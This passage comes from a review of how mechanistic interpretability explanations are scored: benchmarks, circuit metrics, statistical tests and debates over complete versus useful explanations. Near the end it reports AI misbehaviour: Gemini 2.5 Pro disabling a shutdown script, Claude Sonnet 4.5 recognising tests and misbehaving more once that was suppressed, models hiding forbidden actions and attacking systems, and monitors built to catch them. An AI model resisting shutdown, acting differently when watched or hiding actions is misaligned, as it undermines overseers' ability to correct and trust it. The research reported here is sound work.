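| EAP-IG (activations), counterfactual inputs | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

A method's rank on this built network was a poor guide to its rank on trained ones. Exact patching, for example, did worst on the known circuit and best on GPT-2 small, though Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples. The first column also measures which edges a method ranks highly, while the others measure what its circuits output.

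In the causal variable track, distributed alignment search did best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the model's activations. For the variable that holds the answer to an easy science question in Gemma-2 2B, IIA averaged 88% across layers for distributed alignment search, 82% for ordinary coordinates and 70% for sparse autoencoder features. The carry variable was much harder to find, and even in Llama the best method averaged only 52%. A score this low could be due to the method failing to find the variable or to the model adding numbers in some other way.

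*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which three teams submitted eight circuit methods. Averaging the scores from several methods worked well, as did removing unstable edges, whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of prompts. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) presents one of the averaging methods and describes it as the best overall on both CPR and CMD. In the final results, it was strongest on CPR, while a method that removes unstable edges did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

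Many of the differences between entries are too small to support a ranking. On the simple multiple-choice task in Qwen, the same version of EAP-IG had a CMD of 0.14 in MIB's original results and 0.08 in the competition's, a gap of 0.06. The private test set for that task has only 50 questions. By comparison, the best entries on the IOI task in GPT-2 small differed by 0.01.

A method's two scores may also come from different circuits. In the competition's results, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on the IOI task in Gemma. One series of circuits could not produce both scores, because a CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20. The method must have selected one series to raise the logit difference and another to match the model.

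In the other track, one team added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search, which raised the IIA in Llama from 58% to 70% for the variable that holds a city's country. Arad and colleagues warn that the gain may come from the mapping's flexibility, the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that MIB's circuit track is limited to attention heads and whole MLPs, so a good result there is weaker evidence about methods that look for circuits of neurons.

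### Small circuits and the effect of removal

CPR and CMD give little weight to circuits that are small enough to read. The part of the curve below 10% of the edges makes up only about a tenth of the area. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, proposed averaging over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale instead. Their circuit recognition score is

CRS = Σ wⱼ min(1, hⱼ) / Σ wⱼ,

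where hⱼ is the result for the j-th circuit size and wⱼ is the logarithmic spacing around that size. With sizes from 0.1% to 100%, circuits below 10% determine about two-thirds of the score.

The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two series of circuits for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovers part of the behaviour even at the smallest circuit size, while the second scores 0 until the circuit contains about 1% of the model and then overshoots. The second series is slightly better by CPR (1.01 vs 0.94) and CMD (0.05 vs 0.06, where lower is better), but the first is clearly better by CRS (0.76 vs 0.59).

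They also measure what happens when the circuit is removed from the model. Their "kill" score is the share of performance lost,

(F(M) − F(M∖C)) / (F(M) − F(∅)),

which is 1 minus the completeness score of Marks and colleagues. A circuit could get a high kill score because it contains parts that the model needs for almost everything. The "net" score therefore subtracts the average damage to other tasks. If removing a circuit destroys 90% of the performance on its own task and 50% on the others, its net score is 0.4.

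They tested several methods on five tasks in three models. All the figures are CRS values, and all but the last column are averages over the 15 combinations:

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Patching one head at a time (signed) | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
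| EAP-IG (signed) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduce in the same paper, learns which sets of heads do the most damage when removed together. The first three methods are almost equal on faithfulness but differ on net score, which is negative when removing a circuit harms other tasks more than its own. In Qwen3, EAP-IG tended to pick the same heads for different tasks, and its net score was negative on three of the five, a problem that a faithfulness score alone would not have revealed.

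The comparison favours JuntaLearner on kill, because JuntaLearner trains on nearly the same quantity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that Matryoshka Attribution trains on something closer to faithfulness. A weakness of CRS is that it caps every result at 1, so a circuit with three times the model's logit difference counts as perfect. On MIB's tasks, Matryoshka Attribution had a higher CRS for faithfulness than JuntaLearner. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues added up 1 − CMD over 12 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution scored only 1.0 and JuntaLearner scored 9.1, because Matryoshka Attribution's circuits overshot so much. They recommend reporting several summaries together.

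### Three statistical tests

A benchmark ranks methods but doesn't test whether any particular circuit is good enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes three tests that an ideal circuit should pass. Each starts from the assumption, or null hypothesis, that the circuit is ideal in one respect. The circuit fails if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption.

The **equivalence** test assumes that if a circuit is as good as the model, each should outperform the other on about half the prompts. The circuit fails if the share of prompts on which it outperforms the model is significantly outside 40% to 60%. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores 0.001 logits below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scores 5 logits above the model on half the prompts and 5 below it on the rest would pass.

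The **independence** test checks whether a circuit accounts for all of the model's performance on a task. If it does, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to the full model's performance. The test measures the relationship between the two across prompts, then shuffles the full model's scores among the prompts many times, measuring the relationship again after each shuffle. The circuit fails if the original relationship is stronger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

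**Minimality.** Judging whether an edge is surplus requires knowing how much difference a surplus edge typically makes. The paper estimates this with inflated circuits, each made by adding a random path from input to output. Removing one of the added edges, which presumably does nothing useful, gives a reference effect. An edge in the original circuit counts as surplus if the data rule out that its effect is larger than 90% of these reference effects. A circuit fails the test if it has even one surplus edge.

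The paper applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four from trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Share of prompts on which the circuit beats the model | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: reversing a sequence | Pass | Always tied | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: share of "x" tokens | Pass | Always tied | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | 3% | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | 10% | Fail | Pass |
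| IOI | Fail | 24% | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | 7% | Fail | Fail |

The paper is inconsistent on two points. According to the caption of its results table, a tick means that the null hypothesis was rejected, which would mean that the compiled circuits failed every test. In the text and appendix, a tick means a pass, and only this reading fits the conclusions. The docstring circuit's single pass, for minimality, is also doubtful. It is minimal according to the main text, but the appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges have significant effects.

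The compiled circuits' passes are weaker evidence for the tests than they look. Each circuit's output is identical to the model's, so neither ever outperforms the other and the equivalence test can't be run. The paper counts this as a pass because the circuit and the model are equivalent by design.

A circuit can also pass the other tests because there is too little evidence to reject it. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of only 40 text sequences, and the paper did not study how often this test misses a real relationship. The result of the minimality test depends on the effects of the random paths. These were close to zero in the docstring model, so an edge could pass with only a small effect. According to the main text, some of the docstring circuit's edges could be removed without affecting its faithfulness.

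Because these tests are strict, the paper also compares the circuits with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size will usually lack some of the edges the task needs, so this result is less impressive than it sounds, but it does show that the published circuits are far from arbitrary. Both circuits also contain surplus parts. The Greater-Than circuit kept its faithfulness after losing about half its edges, and the IOI circuit did so after losing about a fifth.

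Removing any of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from its complement. But with resample ablation, though not with zero ablation, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model. The paper concludes that the effect of removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it, which is a reason for caution about kill scores too.

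### Proposals for common reporting

Two proposals from 2026 ask researchers to report a wider range of checks. In June, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, listed common mistakes and a way to check for each:

- **Explanations that fail on broader data:** test them on counterfactual inputs and held-out distributions.
- **Hand-picked examples:** use random or complete samples, and report the failures.
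- **No sanity checks:** run the method on a random model or with scrambled labels, and confirm that its results get worse.
- **No causal evidence:** intervene on the model instead of relying on correlations.
- **Results that depend on the altered prompt:** repeat activation patching with several kinds of prompt and report how much the results vary.

Lan and colleagues present these as examples for discussion, not as a definitive checklist. They mainly propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of published work, and gradually develop guidelines from them. They also want a record of the assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, so that readers can see which other claims are in doubt when an assumption or experiment fails.

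In November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, proposed evaluating every method in five ways:

| Dimension | Example of a measure |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Correlation between the importance a method gives to a component and the measured effect of intervening on it |
| Completeness | Share of prompts on which intervening on the chosen components has at least a set effect |
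| Stability | Similarity of the results across random seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Performance lost without the components, performance kept with only the components, and effects on other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | How much better people predict the model's behaviour when they have the explanation |

Researchers would first define the behaviour and choose baselines, then repeat the method with different seeds and settings, and report all five dimensions, including poor results. The fifth dimension, whether people understand the explanation, is a useful addition because MIB, CRS and the three statistical tests don't measure it. It is also the most expensive to measure, since it requires experiments with people.

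Some of the suggested formulas would need more work before they could serve as a standard. The necessity measure, for example, is 1 minus the ratio of the model's performance without the components to its full performance, with no baseline subtracted. If removing the components took a model from 80% on a four-option test to the 25% expected from guessing, their necessity score would be only 69%. Barez and colleagues say that their metrics are not the only correct ones and describe the framework as a starting point.

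Their measure of completeness also differs from both earlier definitions, so two researchers could follow the framework's headings and mean different things by "complete". Like the test that removes the whole circuit, their measure would give a perfect score to {A, B₁} in the model A AND (B₁ OR B₂), although B₂ is missing.

### What agreement on procedure can settle

With a shared procedure, researchers can tell whether two results differ because of the circuits or because of the tests. It also makes it harder to choose the ablation that gives the best score. Lan and colleagues describe a case where a shared procedure might have helped, in which two teams studying how a small network learns group operations reached contradictory conclusions. A third team later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared.

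Agreeing on a benchmark doesn't determine what a circuit is supposed to explain. For example, MIB's counterfactual inputs won't suit someone who wants to know how a model predicts that a name comes next.

The misranked pairs that Geng and colleagues found suggest that a standard score can also be wrong in the same way for everyone. Researchers also couldn't use a shared procedure to choose between explanations that all pass it, such as the 85 faultless XOR circuits that Méloux and colleagues found.

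Mueller and colleagues note that when everyone works on the same tasks, researchers may improve their methods only for a narrow set of prompts. They included two little-studied tasks partly for this reason. The private test data makes it harder to tune a method to particular names or questions, but no harder to tune it to IOI sentences in general.

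## Whether one score should be expected

Researchers could agree on every detail of a benchmark and still disagree about which of two explanations is better. It would be convenient to have one number that ranked any two explanations of a behaviour, whatever anyone wanted them for. There is a simple argument that no such number exists:

1. Explanations of the same behaviour can answer different questions.
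2. The qualities people want in an explanation conflict.
3. Any rule for trading one quality against another reflects a purpose.
4. So no ranking of explanations is independent of purpose.

### Testing the argument

Explanations answer different questions. The naive 13-head IOI circuit is better than the published one for showing which heads reproduce GPT-2 small's average preference between two names, but the published circuit is better for predicting how the model will behave after losing some of those heads. This alone doesn't rule out a single measure, because researchers could state the question first and then apply the same formula to every answer, as statisticians do with R-squared.

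Some conflicts between qualities are less serious than they look. For example, a researcher can reconcile minimality with completeness by looking for the smallest circuit that is both faithful and complete. The conflict between accuracy and size is harder to remove, because a more detailed account usually reproduces more of the model.

Even a real conflict leaves some comparisons open to everyone. If one explanation is at least as good as another in every respect and better in one, nobody has a reason to prefer the other. The difficulty arises when each is better at something. Suppose circuit A has a faithfulness of 0.95 and leaves out 80% of the model, while circuit B has a faithfulness of 0.85 and leaves out 98%. A researcher could combine the two numbers:

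score = w × faithfulness + (1 − w) × share left out.

A wins if w is above 0.64, and B wins if it is below. Nothing about the two circuits determines w.

Description length is the best attempt to weigh an explanation's size against its error without reference to a purpose, since it measures both in bits. But it penalises a mistake according to how improbable the explanation made the model's actual answer, regardless of how much the mistake matters. Failing to predict a misplaced comma can add as many bits as failing to predict that the model will help with an attack. Someone who wants the second mistake to count for more has to add a weight, which depends on what they want the explanation for.

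The score an explanation needs also depends on the purpose. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue, researchers disagree about an attention head in GPT-2 small. The head, also one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, lowers the logit of a word the model is about to predict if that word has already appeared in the text. Restricting the head to roughly this behaviour kept 77% of its effect on the loss, while restricting it to a more specific description kept 30–40%.

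One participant considers this the best existing account of what a component does on ordinary text. Another replies that GPT-2 small itself closes most of the performance gap between a mean-ablated model and GPT-4, so an explanation that recovers a high percentage may cover only the easy parts of language. That participant roughly estimates that an explanation of less than 98% of GPT-4's performance describes a model no better than GPT-3.5. Ruling out dangerous behaviour specific to GPT-4 might therefore require explaining about 99%, while fixing a particular fault might require only a rough understanding of one mechanism.

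The argument therefore succeeds, but it only rules out a complete ranking that everyone must accept. Minimum standards are still possible, such as the requirement that a method shouldn't find an equally good explanation in a network with random weights.

### One measure for each purpose

Someone could accept all this and reply that statisticians manage perfectly well without a single measure. To choose between statistical models, for example, they often use one of two scores:

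AIC = 2k − 2 ln L  and  BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the highest probability the model can give to the data. A lower score is better. AIC suits predicting new data well, and BIC suits identifying the true model among the candidates. If an extra parameter raises 2 ln L by 5 with 1,000 observations, AIC falls by 3 and favours the larger model, while BIC rises by 1.9 and favours the smaller one. Statisticians report which score they used, and readers know what it is for.

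Interpretability researchers could do the same, and MIB's separate scores for helpful parts and for all influential parts are a start. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes treating explanations themselves as statistical estimates. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon in a brain scanner photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods have likewise produced plausible explanations of random networks. They want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

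The comparison with statistics is limited, though, because an estimate needs a definite quantity to estimate, and the searches on XOR networks showed that more than one explanation may fit the evidence. Méloux and colleagues treat this as one cause of the field's false discoveries. A purpose also has to be quite specific to determine a measure. "Understanding the model" is too vague, but "predicting which name the model prefers after the loss of any one head" is specific enough.

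### Explanatory virtues

Philosophers of science have long asked what makes one explanation better than another. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, combines four of their answers into a framework of explanatory virtues, meaning qualities that count in an explanation's favour:

| View | What makes an explanation good |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | It was plausible beforehand and makes the observations likely |
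| Kuhnian, after the historian Thomas Kuhn | It is accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful |
| Deutschian, after the physicist David Deutsch | Nobody could change its details without spoiling it |
| Nomological, from the Greek for "law" | It derives what happened from general laws |

These views can be tested on two explanations of the IOI task, the published circuit and the version with 63 parts restored. The restored version reproduces far more of the model's errors.

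A Bayesian would weigh the larger circuit's better fit against its extra detail. Reporting which of the 26,000 test sentences GPT-2 small gets wrong takes about 760 fewer bits with the larger circuit than with the published one. If the Bayesian halves an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit it takes to state, the larger circuit is more probable as long as each added part takes less than about 12 bits to describe. Picking out one of 144 heads at one of 14 token positions takes 11 bits, which leaves only about one bit to say what the part does. The two circuits are therefore close to tied, and a larger set of test sentences would favour the larger circuit.

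By Kuhn's criteria, the larger circuit is more accurate and the published one is simpler. Both have been fruitful, since the published one led to the successful prediction about repeated names and the larger one led to the finding that the object in the sentence contributes to some errors.

Deutsch's criterion gives a mixed result. The published explanation gives each class of heads a role, and swapping the roles of two classes would contradict the experiments. But its list of backup heads is easy to change because it depends on an arbitrary cut-off. The larger circuit's list of parts is harder to change, since random additions reproduced far fewer errors, but most of its new parts have no stated role.

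Neither explanation derives the behaviour from a general law. The published one comes closer, because it uses induction heads, which researchers have found in many models.

The four views give no overall ranking of explanations unless someone decides how much each virtue counts. *Evaluating Explanations* describes its framework as pluralist, and Kuhn argued that scientists who accept the same criteria can reasonably weigh them differently. The framework is more useful for noticing what the usual scores omit. Faithfulness, completeness and minimality, for instance, do not measure whether an explanation accounts for several behaviours at once. The paper recommends more work on such unifying explanations, on universal principles for neural networks and on a clear definition of simplicity.

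### Whether there is something to be right about

Using several scores doesn't make every explanation equally true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that explanations should be judged against the network's own computation. Their "ur-explanation" is an idealised account of a network's behaviour in terms of its learned internal structures. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. In practice, the intermediate states that the explanation gives for each layer should closely match the network's activations on the relevant inputs. Ordinary faithfulness, which they call behavioural, requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the network.

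The false account of the XOR network, in which each neuron copies one input, shows the difference. It has perfect behavioural faithfulness, but on the input (0, 1) it implies that the neurons output 0 and 1, when they actually output 1 and 0. Across all inputs, it matches six of the eight activations, while the true account matches all eight.

This is a good reason to think that explanations can be right or wrong about a network regardless of anyone's purpose, but it doesn't provide a single score. A researcher still has to choose the inputs and a measure of closeness, and translate a statement such as "this name occurs twice" into a pattern of activations. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough translation can make almost any algorithm match the network. A complete list of the network's activations would also match perfectly, but it would explain nothing. So two people can agree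 about what a network does and still disagree about which incomplete description of it is better.

### Usefulness as the test

Another response is to judge explanations by what people can do with them. On this engineering view, finding that pictures of dogs activate a neuron gives only a hypothesis about what the neuron does. The hypothesis becomes valuable when someone uses it, for example by removing the neuron to change how the network classifies dogs. It also has to bring more benefit than simpler methods would, so participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* call for direct comparisons with other methods.

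Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a version of this view after working on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team had measured progress by how well an autoencoder reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what reducing the error without eliminating it implied about the autoencoder's uses. The team learned more by testing the practical prediction that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, and found that they generally didn't.

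Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend proxy tasks, which have an objective result on today's models and track progress towards a more important goal. Their main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler technique, despite years of work on them.

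Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside the model. The DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when it was told to allow the shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two incompatible instructions, to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

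Later comparisons were more favourable to interpretability, but the results depended on the task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used to steer a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.

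*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) tests a method that translates activations into text. One language model describes the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description. Training rewards only the reconstruction, so it doesn't directly encourage true or readable descriptions. But AI agents that used the method to investigate a deliberately misaligned model outperformed the baselines. For anyone who wants to audit models, this result is more informative than the reconstruction error.

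Usefulness doesn't give a single score either, because an explanation can be useful for one task and useless for another. A proxy task can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark but fail on a model that deceives strategically.

### The case for complete explanations

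The main objection to usefulness as a test is that false explanations can be useful. Astronomers predicted the positions of planets for centuries with a model that put the Earth at the centre. Similarly, if the vector suppressed Claude's recognition of tests, that would explain why its misbehaviour rose from 0% to 8%, but a vector that simply made the model behave worse could have had the same effect. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs evidence about the mechanism, or at least a comparison with other vectors of the same size.

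An explanation's accuracy matters most for failures that researchers can't observe. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of finding no failure, so a false explanation that predicts perfect safety would almost certainly pass those tests. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the Alignment Research Center's plan for this problem. Researchers would detect structure as a model acquires it in training, use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and train the model to lower that estimate. The plan has a practical purpose, but it requires accurate knowledge of the learned algorithm.

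Other researchers still hope to read a network like a computer program. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe this as a search for a global account, one that holds in every context. One obstacle is that components that never interact on real text can still be strongly connected in the weights. Turner and colleagues study such connections in a one-layer transformer and score each weight in two ways, by the size of its effect on the output and by whether it helps or harms performance.

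Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, is among the most optimistic defenders of studying a network's own mechanisms. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata now thinks that an image-model neuron, famous as a sign of hopeless complexity because it responded to both cats and cars, responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, if one counts their positive and negative activations separately. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what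 they do.

*MIT Technology Review* quoted two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' internal processes that anyone understands at below 0.01%. The figures of 90% and 0.01% needn't contradict each other, because Cammarata counts neurons with a recognisable function, while Hilton presumably means the whole computation. Researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how billions of them work together.

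Cammarata doesn't consider a single score very important, because the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. The essay includes the figure because early readers felt lost without it. Even as a committed defender of studying mechanisms, Cammarata treats a summary score as a rough guide and warns against optimising it.

The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, and they disagree mostly about how long to pursue an explanation before it has to prove useful. Nanda and colleagues don't want ambitious reverse engineering to stop, and they accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries. One commenter on their post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its eventual uses. Nanda and colleagues also count a surprising prediction as a proxy task if it could have turned out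 false, and someone who seeks a complete explanation can accept that test too.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic was long the best-known supporter of complete explanations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the company's interpretability team had moved away from this aim. The team now focuses on research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at several levels of abstraction.

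Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to get, but translating activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. The team doesn't yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

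The announcement is evidence about what one well-funded team expects to achieve soon. It doesn't show that complete explanations are impossible or settle how to measure a circuit's quality. A team with a perfect way to grade circuits could still stop looking for complete ones because they take too long to find.

The change does affect which measurements the team needs most. A monitor's quality depends on how many dangerous actions it misses and how many false alarms it raises, and researchers can estimate both without a circuit. An incident investigation, however, aims to find out why the model acted as it did. If investigators blame the wrong mechanism, retraining the model may stop the behaviour in their tests without removing its cause.
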